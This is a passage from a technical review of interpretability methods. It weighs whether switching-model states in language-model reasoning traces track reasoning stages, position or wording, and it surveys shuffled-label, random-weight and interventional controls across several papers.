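A better comparison would use artificial label sequences generated from the fitted table T, with the same lengths as the real ones. Their persistence would come only from first-order transitions, so a larger residual in the real labels would indicate that each label depends on more than the one before it.

Harrasse and colleagues' other check addresses the question more directly by using the BIC to compare a first-order chain with a second-order one, in which the next state depends on the last two. The BIC favoured the first-order chain in most runs for the networks trained for reasoning. However, the labels came from a smoothing algorithm that assumes a first-order chain, which may have biased the comparison towards that result. With five states, the BIC also penalises the second-order chain for its 80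 extra parameters, so it could easily miss a modest amount of additional memory in a small dataset.

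## Do the states track reasoning, or position and wording?

Labels can beat every kind of shuffle described so far without tracking reasoning. Suppose one state covers the first third of every trace, another the middle third and another the last. If the activations move differently in each third, the correct labels will predict better than shuffled ones, even though they only indicate how far along the trace a step is. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

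### One paper matched its states to stages of reasoning

Harrasse and colleagues listed reasoning stages by hand, including problem setup, planning, fact retrieval, computation, uncertainty management, self-checking and the final answer. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to assign a stage to every sentence of the GSM8K traces, then counted how often each stage occurred in each state.

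In Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the uncertainty-management steps and 68% of the self-checking steps. Llama-8B also had a single state for both, while Qwen-14B had a separate state for each. All three models had a state for giving the final answer. Setup and planning steps were spread more thinly across states.

The percentages are hard to judge without knowing the state's share of all sentences. A state that holds 78% of the sentences in one stage is notable if it holds a fifth of sentences overall, but not if it holds 70%. The overall share seems closer to a fifth, because the distilled Qwen-1.5B effectively used 4.8 states on GSM8K at its last layer.

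Even a strong match between states and stages could come from position or wording, and the stage analysis controls for neither. Setup comes first, checking comes after the work being checked, and the final answer comes last. Doubtful sentences tend to contain words like "wait" and "maybe", which the annotating model saw when it chose the stage. The activations come from the last token of each sentence, often a punctuation mark, so a state might partly separate question marks from full stops.

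Harrasse and colleagues annotated only GSM8K because they had found the states to be consistent across benchmarks. In the transfer experiment described earlier, which used one frozen encoder for every benchmark, they compared the fitted systems for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro. The similarity was at least 0.85 between transition tables and at least 0.76 between state centroids. They take this as evidence that the states reflect how the network reasons rather than the surface statistics of one dataset.

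These scores are less impressive than they look. The similarity of two transition tables is

S = 1 − ‖T₁ − T₂‖ / √(2K)

after matching up the states as well as possible. Take two four-state systems that both stay put with probability 0.8. When the first one switches, it always moves to the next state in a fixed cycle, while the second jumps to any other state at random. Their similarity is 0.88, so a score of 0.85 may mean little more than similar persistence. For the centroids, Harrasse and colleagues first rotated one set to fit the other, which hides differences in where the states lie.

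States that tracked position would also carry over between benchmarks, because traces on all of them open with a problem and close with an answer. The fourth benchmark, MATH-500, went through the same encoder but is not listed among the consistent benchmarks. This omission matters because the other paper used the same kind of problem.

### The other paper found position instead

In an ICML workshop paper, Gupta and Kumar fitted switching linear models to activations from 997 traces on MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from. The activations came from layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Harrasse and colleagues also studied. The states did not recover the annotated phases of reasoning under any of three experimental conditions, but they did follow position in the trace and, more weakly, token type. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process without discrete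 phases.

They measured the match with phases by normalised mutual information (NMI), which never exceeded 0.005. Mutual information is the amount that knowing the state s reduces uncertainty about the phase f:

I = Σ p(s, f) log [ p(s, f) / ( p(s) p(f) ) ]

A common way to calculate normalised mutual information (NMI) is to divide the mutual information by the average of the two variables' entropies (their uncertainties), so that 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. With two equally common states and two equally common phases, an NMI of 0.005 means they agree on about 54% of steps, compared with 50% by chance.

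The 78% figure can be converted to NMI for comparison. Suppose 5% of sentences manage uncertainty and 78% of those fall in a state that holds 20% of all sentences. The NMI between being in that state and managing uncertainty is then 0.12, which is 24 times the highest value in the other paper. If the state holds 70% of all sentences, the NMI is only 0.002, and the papers don't conflict. So the papers disagree, provided the state is of ordinary size.

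For position and token type, Gupta and Kumar report a different statistic, chi-squared, with values of 2,343 and 293. It compares the number of steps in each combination of state and position with the number expected if the two were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If the steps are independent, both values are far too large to be due to chance. But chi-squared, unlike NMI, grows with the amount of data. Copying every trace once would double chi-squared and leave NMI unchanged.

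For a weak association, the mutual information is roughly χ²/(2N), where N is the number of steps. The next table converts the 2,343 into an NMI, assuming two equally common states and a trace cut in half.

| Number of steps | NMI between state and position |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 |

If each trace has a hundred sentences and each sentence is a step, the 997 traces contain about 100,000 steps. The states would then follow position only slightly better than they follow phases, and would mostly follow something else. If the steps are tokens instead, the link with position could be even weaker. The claim that the states capture position therefore needs an effect size as well as a significance test.

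Activations at phase boundaries differed from those at other steps along the second principal component, with a Cohen's d of −0.293, which means the two averages were 0.29 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by 88%. Gupta and Kumar also found no relation between how much the activations vary along a direction and how well that direction separates the phases (a rank correlation of −0.025). They argue that principal component analysis (PCA) therefore discards the phase signal, because it keeps the directions with the most variance.

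This last finding weakens their conclusion. If the compression removes phases before the fit, the fit would have found none whether or not the network has any. The link with position is also inconclusive, because states would follow position both if the analyst had cut a smooth drift into pieces, much as with the two lines on the x² curve, and if the network went through discrete phases in a fixed order.

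### Which differences in design could explain the disagreement?

| | Harrasse and colleagues | Gupta and Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the 8B Llama network | 22 and 31 (the last) | 16 |
| Traces matched to phases | GSM8K | MATH |
| Step | sentence | not given in the abstract |
| Compression | CEBRA, contrastive | apparently PCA |
| Annotator | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not given in the abstract |
| Measure of the match | share of each stage in each state | NMI |

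The choice of layer is probably not the reason. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained probes (simple classifiers that predict a label from an activation) to recognise eight reasoning operations, such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers of three networks from the Qwen and Gemma families, and layers 16 and 22 are both in the middle of a 32-layer network.

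Poor annotation alone can't account for an NMI of 0.005. In the same study, GPT-5 assigned the operations and agreed with a majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages, or 76%. With two equally common phases, errors at that rate would reduce a perfect match to an NMI of about 0.2. A much worse annotator could lower the NMI further, and a 7-billion-parameter annotator may well be worse than GPT-5.

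Whether each step is a token or a sentence could matter more. Carson and Reisizadeh found that activations shift much further between consecutive sentences than between consecutive tokens. If Gupta and Kumar used tokens, as their analysis of token types suggests, the most visible switches may have been between words, numbers and symbols. Changes between phases that last several sentences would then be slower and less visible.

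Compression seems the most likely cause, though it doesn't clearly favour either paper. CEBRA can easily keep neighbouring sentences together by encoding each one's position in the trace. It may therefore amplify position, and also the stages, because they come in a rough order. The control with random pairs removes this advantage of encoding position, but Harrasse and colleagues did not repeat the stage analysis with it.

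PCA need not remove the information about phases. Jeong and colleagues reduced the activations to 128 principal components, and their probes could still recognise the operations with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the right kind above a random example of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing.) However, a probe is trained on labels to find the relevant directions, while a switching model is fitted without labels and its states settle wherever they improve the fit most. Phases may therefore be readable from the activations even when no fitted state corresponds to them.

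### Activations contain both position and wording

A token's position in a reasoning trace is easy to read from activations. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes worked, though less well on longer traces. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues found that activations follow a path that makes exactly one turn over a reasoning chain, and that this signal grows steadily stronger from layer to layer. This may be another reason the state-swap drop is larger in late layers, because states that follow position would be further apart there.

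Researchers sometimes treat a link between their states and position as evidence for the states, although states that encoded only position would show that link at least as strongly. For example, *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that the average position of each cluster agreed well with the expected order of reasoning, and took this as confirmation that the clusters are natural phases.

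Wording can also make a feature seem to track reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to respond to reasoning. For each feature, the researchers took the tokens that activated it most and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. The tokens alone made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the network, layer and dataset.

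Jeong and colleagues tested whether position or wording could explain how well probes detected their eight operations. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only a passage's position had an AUROC of 0.72, one given only its words had 0.85, and the probe on activations had 0.94. For Gemma4-31B, the figures were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. When they compared only passages from the same fifth of a trace, the probes still scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The Qwen3-8B probes also scored 0.92 on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation.

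So activations contain information about the kind of reasoning beyond position and individual words. The control for wording is weaker than the control for position, because the text classifiers counted words and ignored their order. GPT-5 had assigned every operation from the text, so a better text classifier could presumably predict the operations as well as the activations do. These results also don't show that a switching model's states capture the same information.

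### Shuffling labels only within a position

The state-swap ablation can test this directly if it swaps labels only between steps at the same point in their traces. Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) used such a shuffle on a different kind of label in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a written-out chain of thought and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the network had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the run then gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted the label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B over 25 tasks.

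Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* that activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore have learned only whether a token comes early in the chain.

As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among all activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. Each position kept its success rate, so the new probes could learn only those rates. They scored an average of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. The real probes scored higher in all 50 combinations of task and network. The difference, known as selectivity, averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and the smallest was 0.042.

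These labels record the outcomes of an intervention rather than phases of reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a switching model's states track reasoning. The shuffle also moves labels between questions, so a probe could outperform the control partly by detecting questions on which many activations recover the answer.

In a switching model, the analyst would keep the dynamics maps fixed and shuffle the labels in the same way. For example, suppose there are 20 steps, ten from early in their traces and ten from late. The current value doesn't help predict the next one, so each state's map predicts an average. The next value is 10 for every early step and 0 for every late one. The fitted model gives label 1 to eight early steps and two late ones, and label 2 to the rest.

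The next value averages 8 under label 1 and 2 under label 2, so the maps predict those values, and R² is 0.36. An ordinary time shuffle lowers R² to −0.36 on average. But if the early steps exchange labels only with one another, they still have eight predictions of 8 and two of 2, and the next value is 10 in every case, so their total error stays the same. The error for the late steps doesn't change either, so R² stays at exactly 0.36.

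In a contrasting example with the same labels, the state determines the next value, which is 10 after label 1 and 0 after label 2, wherever the step lies.

| What decides the next value | R², right labels | Drop, time shuffle | Drop, within-position shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 |
| State | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.28 |

In the last row, the drop is smaller for the within-position shuffle only because that shuffle changes fewer labels, 32% instead of 50%. Dividing the drop by the share of labels changed gives 4 for both shuffles.

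That share should always be reported with the result. If states and position coincide perfectly, both the share and the drop fall to zero, even if the states are real. The width of the position bins also matters, since position still varies a lot within a bin that covers half the trace. A map shuffle can't be used here because it moves every step in a state at once.

The same method can control for wording, for example by shuffling labels only among sentences that end with the same kind of token or open with the same word. Shuffling only among sentences of the same annotated stage tests whether the states carry information beyond the stages. If the drop disappears under this restriction, the states add nothing beyond the stages, as we'd expect if the two are the same.

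With many restrictions at once, some groups will contain too few steps to shuffle. The analyst can then add position and sentence type as inputs to the pooled map and measure how much the states improve its predictions. In the first row of the table, the pooled map predicts perfectly with position as an input, so the states add nothing.

### An experiment that could decide

Both papers studied the same distilled Llama network, so a direct comparison is feasible. A researcher could collect its traces on GSM8K and MATH, have one annotator label the stages in both, and check a sample by hand. They could then fit switching models at one layer, using every combination of CEBRA or PCA with sentences or tokens, and report the NMI of each fit's states with stage, position and token type. Computing the NMI with stage within narrow position bins would show how much of the match between states and stages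 is due to position.

If the match on GSM8K disappears within the bins, the states found by Harrasse and colleagues mostly tracked position. If it persists there, and on MATH too, then Gupta and Kumar failed to find phases because of their compression or their choice of step, and the four combinations would show which. If it persists on GSM8K but not on MATH, I'd take that to mean that the states are specific to short, formulaic solutions to grade-school problems. Annotating only GSM8K would then have hidden the most important result.

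## What have shuffled and randomised controls shown elsewhere in interpretability?

In a shuffled or randomised control, the researcher breaks one link, keeps everything else the same, and repeats the analysis. If the result disappears, it depended on that link, and if it survives, the remaining parts are enough to produce it.

The state-swap ablation breaks the link between labels and dynamics maps. Other researchers have randomised earlier stages: the order of the activations, the network's weights and the text it was trained on. In this table, a result passes if it disappears or shrinks substantially under the control.

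| Control | What stays the same | What it breaks | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels, then train a probe | Activations, label frequencies | Match between labels and activations | The method finds as much in any labels |
| Give each word a random label, then train a probe | Activations, one label per word | Meaning of the labels | The probe could memorise any labels equally well |
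| Shuffle the states' labels, keep the maps (state swap) | Activations, fitted maps | Match between labels and maps | The maps are interchangeable |
| Shuffle the order of the activations, then refit | The set of activations in each trace | Their order | Clusters alone produce the result |
| Shuffle the words of the input | The network, the words | Word order | The words alone produce the result |
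| Randomise the weights | Architecture, text, labels | Everything the network learned | Text and architecture alone produce the result |
| Shuffle the words of the training text | Architecture, the words in each sentence | Word order during training | Learning which words occur together is enough |

Each control rules out only one explanation, so a study may need several. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, probes limited to 64 random combinations of the activations, and classifiers that saw only short runs of characters from the text. A probe that easily beats the shuffled-label probes may still do no better than the character classifiers, in which case the wording of the text is enough to explain its success.

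### Random labels measure how much a probe can memorise

A probe may succeed because the network represents a property or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control to distinguish the two. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had from the activations of ELMo, an early language network that is not a transformer. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

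They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe memorised arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the probe to 10 units barely lowered that accuracy. Dropout, which was the usual way to limit a probe's complexity and works by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help.

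Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real task and the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research.

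An ordinary label shuffle is an easier test to pass. It gives each example a random label, so memorising the labels doesn't help the probe on new examples. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the correctness of medical answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77, but averaged 0.49 when trained on shuffled labels. The shuffle would also remove a spurious link, such as one between correctness and the topic of the question, so this drop is not enough to show that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure, as the paper concludes.

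In the same experiment, the shuffled probes averaged 0.49 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.62 for one network. A researcher who reports the best layer for the real labels should therefore compare it with the best layer for the shuffled labels.

Shuffled probes can also score above chance. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), they scored 0.33 to 0.42 where chance was 0.28, and the author could not find out why. Each score came from a single shuffled fit, so it is unclear how much such scores vary. Repeating the shuffle would at least show whether the excess is consistent.

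*LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes models that predicted properties of concepts from the embeddings of BERT, an early transformer. The properties came from feature norms, which are lists of attributes that people give for a concept. The models scored nearly as well after the researchers shuffled the features. The shuffle preserved the range of values and the number of zeros, which were apparently enough for a high score. Completely random features, which lacked this structure, gave poor scores.

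For labels that form sequences, *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved each label sequence as a whole to another input before training the control probes. This preserves the runs and the typical label at each position, much like borrowing labels from another trace. On one task, the control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, about the same as guessing from position alone (24.2%), while the real probes reached 100%. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of what the real probes learned, although it explains all of what the control probes learned.

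### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Selectivity assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same three probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Two were ordinary probes, and the third was a prompting probe, which trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

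| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy was lower for all three probes when the network's weights were random than when they were trained, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. Training probably makes it easier to tell which word is present, and therefore easier for a probe to memorise a tag for each word. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a probe is powerful or that the network represents words clearly.

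Testing probes on a network with random weights can reverse their ranking. On the trained network, prompting was the least selective probe, with a difference of 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. With random weights, it did little better on the real tags than always guessing the most common one (12.6%), so Li and colleagues consider it the probe that learns least by itself. Their argument is weaker for prompting than for the other two probes. Prompting relies on the network to make its predictions, so randomising the weights damages the probe as well as the representation. The ordinary probes still show that control accuracy depends on the network.

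### Refitting after the shuffle asks a different question from the state swap

The label controls above retrain the probe on meaningless labels to measure how much the fitting procedure can extract from them. The state swap keeps the fitted maps and measures how badly they predict when applied to the wrong states.

Refitting the maps after each shuffle matters most in small datasets. For example, a trace might contain 100 steps of independent three-dimensional noise, each randomly assigned one of seven states. Fitting a separate map for each state would give an R² of about 0.27 by chance, compared with 0.03 for a single pooled map. Swapping states without refitting the maps would then lower R² by more than 0.5, which looks like strong evidence for the states. Refitting after each shuffle would leave R² at about 0.27, showing that the original labels fit no better than shuffled ones.

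In a large dataset, maps refitted to shuffled labels approach the pooled map, so the fall in R² approaches the original gain over it. But refitting the maps does not account for the fact that EM fitted the original labels, and not the shuffled ones, to the data. A full test of the method's capacity must also infer the labels again, as Harrasse and colleagues did after scrambling the sentences.

Control tasks suggest another test for discovered states. The analyst could cut the activation space into K random regions, label each step by its region, and fit a map to each region. These labels would be arbitrary but consistent, like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On the x² curve from earlier, a single cut at a random point gives an average gain of 0.67, about 70% of the gain from the best cut. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.8 and 0.4, where both states have the same inputs, random cuts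 give no gain. If random regions achieve most of the gain in real activations, the fitted states mainly make the model more flexible.

### Shuffling the order of activations: a reported zero that was not zero

A control is only useful if readers can see how much the result changed. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) treat generated text as a path through activation space. They summarise each path by the average distance between successive activations (continuity, C), how well the activations separate into clusters, and how much they form loops and other shapes. They then use a regression to predict each text's log-perplexity, meaning how improbable it is under another network, from these three measures and the generation settings.

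They repeated the regression under three controls. The appendix states that all three bring the coefficient of C close to zero and make it non-significant, but the appendix's own table, in the latest version of the paper, disagrees:

| Condition | Coefficient of C | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | −0.959 | yes |
| Order of activations shuffled | −0.553 | yes |
| Activations replaced by random vectors | −9.378 | no |
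| Measures shuffled among texts | −0.016 | no |

After the order shuffle, 58% of the coefficient remained, and p was still below 0.001. The main text's claim that shuffling "drastically attenuates" the coefficient is closer to the table but still too strong.

The 42% reduction may reflect a change in the scale of C rather than a loss of predictive power. A coefficient depends on the units of its variable. Shuffling normally raises C, because two random activations from a text lie further apart than two neighbours. If shuffling multiplied every text's C by 1.74, the coefficient would shrink from −0.959 to −0.553 even though C predicted just as well. The coefficient for random vectors is also hard to interpret. It is almost ten times the original but not significant, presumably because C hardly varies between texts made of random vectors. Reporting the share of variance that C explains before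 and after the shuffle would avoid this problem of scale.

The controls also start from a coefficient of −0.959, although the theory predicts a positive one and the main regression gives +0.015. They therefore don't test the effect that the paper reports elsewhere.

The order shuffle can't test the other two measures, because both depend only on which points a text contains, not on their order. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the clusters are significantly better separated than in a time-shuffled baseline. Either that shuffle changed more than the order, or the difference has some other cause. The gain that Harrasse and colleagues measured, however, disappeared under their order shuffle.

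Researchers can also shuffle the text a network reads, which changes the network's computation and not just the analyst's recording of it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), networks had to extract an answer from a finished chain of thought for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Shuffling the words left accuracy between 62% and 90%. Replacing the words with random ones reduced it to at most 2.7%, and shuffling the tokens, which breaks up words, reduced it to 1.3% for one network and 3.3% for another.

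Order can matter a lot for predicting the next activation but little for extracting an answer. But a finished chain often contains its answer, so the extraction results don't show that a network could reason equally well in any order.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that most of the units associated with particular languages were the same after the researchers shuffled the words of the input. These units must therefore respond largely to something that shuffling preserves, such as the vocabulary or the script.

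### Random networks can produce convincing explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from networks with random weights. Heat maps of the important parts of an image can stay plausible after researchers randomise the weights. Sparse autoencoders find readable features in random transformers, and other methods find circuits or algorithms in them.

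In the paper's own small example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. For every layer, they tested whether each principal component correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the 0.05 threshold, as they would by chance. With 600 tests, for example, about 30 would pass even if nothing were related.

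Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. The better-than-chance probes in the same example are harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn from these that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and count how many score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value formula is the same as for random shuffles, so 20 copies can give a p-value as low as 0.048.

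The paper tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks:

| Task | Trained network against random copies |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160M | Significantly better by the final layers |

Probes on every trained layer of BERT beat random guessing on sentiment by a wide margin, so by that usual baseline the whole network would have seemed to represent sentiment. The test shows that these probes found no more information about sentiment in BERT than in a random network, but not that BERT lacks such information.

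For the third task, the random copies kept the trained network's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 once random layers had processed them. By the final layers, the trained network's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies. The paper describes this improvement as slight, and it spans so many standard deviations because the random copies varied so little.

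### A label shuffle cannot replace a random network

A label shuffle tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all. Even a random network's activations usually are, because they still depend on the text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the hidden-layer probe identified 47.9% of the parts of speech from the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights. A probe trained on shuffled tags could do little better than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%. The random network would therefore pass a label shuffle easily, although it has learned nothing.

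The state swap has the same limitation. If the text moves between kinds of sentence, a switching model may find states in the activations of any network that processes it, and shuffling the state labels would make the predictions worse.

To test discovered states against random networks, the analyst would:

1. Take the traces that the trained network wrote and keep them as text. A random network can't write usable traces of its own.
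2. Feed them to copies of the network with random weights, and record the activations at the same layer and at the end of each sentence.
3. Train a new encoder and fit a new switching model for each copy, using the same procedure as for the trained network.
4. Compare the gain, the drop and the persistence of the states with those of the trained network.

Random networks may well produce persistent states. With random weights, attention tends to spread almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so each activation includes something close to an average of the trace so far. After 1,000 tokens, a new sentence of 30 tokens makes up about 3% of that average, so neighbouring sentences would have similar activations however the reasoning proceeds.

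The choice of what to randomise also matters. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the experiment on place names, would test what the layers add to the vocabulary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as an easy control. This control would be useless for a refitted switching model, because rotating every activation in the same way only rotates the maps, and a linear system predicts equally well before and after.

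The test would be particularly useful for comparing networks before and after reasoning training. To check whether correctness explained the difference in persistence, Harrasse and colleagues used only GSM8K problems that both networks solved. For Qwen2.5-14B, 1,116 problems qualified, and the average run was 2.9 sentences in the base network and 8.7 in the distilled one. But each network wrote its own traces, so the text still differed. If random networks also had longer runs on the distilled network's traces, at least part of the difference would come from the text.

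The base networks serve as a partial control, since they have the same architecture but no reasoning training. They also showed a drop under the state-swap ablation, so the drop is not specific to networks trained to reason. Harrasse and colleagues also fitted switching models at several points during a reasoning fine-tuning run. The transition tables became most distinctive midway through, but the probability of staying in a state fell over the run, so more distinctive transitions and longer-lasting states don't always develop together. The researchers suggest that persistence may need longer or fuller training.

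### Networks trained on shuffled text

Randomising a network's weights removes everything it has learned. Training a network on shuffled text prevents it from learning word order, but it can still learn which words occur together.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used a network of this kind as a control in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, a study of structural probes. These probes are meant to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree. The probe projects the activations into 64 dimensions so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree, then connects the words by the shortest possible set of links.

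Vigneaux and colleagues scored probes on each grammatical relation separately in five ordinary networks. Probes did worse when the related words were far apart in the sentence, and when the relation's head (the word the other depends on) could be many dissimilar words. These two factors explained most of the differences in accuracy. The researchers then repeated the analysis on a version of the transformer RoBERTa that earlier researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. None of the findings held for that version, so they conclude that information about which words occur together cannot account for the findings.

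This is stronger evidence than shuffled labels could provide, because the control network had learned from real vocabulary. However, it had trained on scrambled sentences and then processed ordinary ones, so some of the difference may come from this mismatch and not from a lack of grammatical knowledge.

A similar experiment could test whether persistent states come from learning to reason in order. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a base network on ordinary reasoning traces and another on the same traces with their sentences scrambled, then run both on the same ordinary traces. If the states lasted equally long in both copies, the order of the reasoning in training would not explain their persistence. If they lasted longer in the first copy, the cause could still be that the second was tested on traces unlike its training data, so the researcher should also compare the two copies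 on scrambled traces.

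## Does a drop show that the network itself uses the states?

A drop does not by itself show that the network uses the states. The state-swap ablation works on a recording, so the network's activations, text and final answer stay unchanged. Because the ablation intervenes only on the fitted model, it provides only observational evidence about the network.

### The case for calling the ablation causal

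Harrasse and colleagues introduce the ablation as a test of whether the states are "functionally necessary". This has some merit, because the test changes one part of a system, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect, as any experiment on a mechanism does. The conclusion holds for the fitted model, because its predictions depend on pairing labels with the right maps. Harrasse and colleagues also frame their question as one about prediction and do not assume that what they call a reasoning policy sits in any particular component of the network.

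Experimenting on a stand-in is also reasonable in principle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler system that should answer chosen questions about the network. But the state swap only shows what the surrogate would do if its state were different, while the claim that the network uses its states is about what the network would do. The same paper lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed as one of four ways interpretability findings fail.

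Suppose an engineer adds one number to a network's residual stream. The number follows the "halve" and "add two" rules from earlier, and no later layer uses it. A switching model with those two rules would show the same drop as before, 5.8 for the six-step trace, but deleting the number would not change the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about probes, using a small network built so that the information a probe finds plays no causal role.

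The form of the switching equation also does not match how a transformer computes. The equation calculates the next sentence's vector from the current one, but each layer of a transformer takes its input from the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones. The layer-22 activation at the end of one sentence can therefore affect the layer-22 activation at the end of the next only by changing the text in between. If an experimenter altered the first activation and kept the text fixed, the second would not change, although the fitted map predicts that it would.

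### Neuroscientists have the same problem with state-space models

Switching systems belong to a larger family called state-space models, which describe recordings through hidden variables that evolve over time. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, point out that ordinary fits of these models capture only statistical associations and can't be interpreted causally. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, give an example from research on decisions. Brain activity might decay towards a resting point, accumulate evidence along a line, or fall into one of two wells, and these three mechanisms can produce indistinguishable recordings.

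Both papers therefore fit models to experiments in which stimulation sets some of the hidden variables from outside:

xₜ₊₁ = m ⊙ g(xₜ) + B uₜ + noise

Here x holds the hidden variables, g is the rule they follow without stimulation, u is the stimulation and B determines which variables it reaches. The mask m is 0 for stimulated variables and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a stimulated variable no longer depends on its own past. In a simulated two-well system, a flexible model fitted with interventions recovered the system. The same kind of model fitted without interventions failed to recover the movement between wells, and a linear model fitted with interventions merged the two wells into one.

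Switching systems are a partial exception. If the noise differs between states, observations alone can determine the hidden variables, except for their order, scale and shift. But like the identifiability result described earlier, this result assumes that the data come from a switching system, and it doesn't show whether the network would follow that system after a disturbance.

### Tests that change the network

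In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on another input. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but inserts that location's activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3, or 12.

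They applied the method to two networks trained on a logical inference task. The one based on BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and the interventions showed that it partly followed the logical structure they had hypothesised. The other, an older recurrent design, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure. Agreement between a network and a hypothesised algorithm supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested, though *PLOT* (2026) cautions that it doesn't establish an exact match.

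Interventions can also show that information is readable at a place where the network doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined how networks write rhyming couplets. Probes found information about upcoming words in the activations, but changing the activation at the line break influenced the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, from about layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, influencing the rhyme required changing the activation at the last word of the line.

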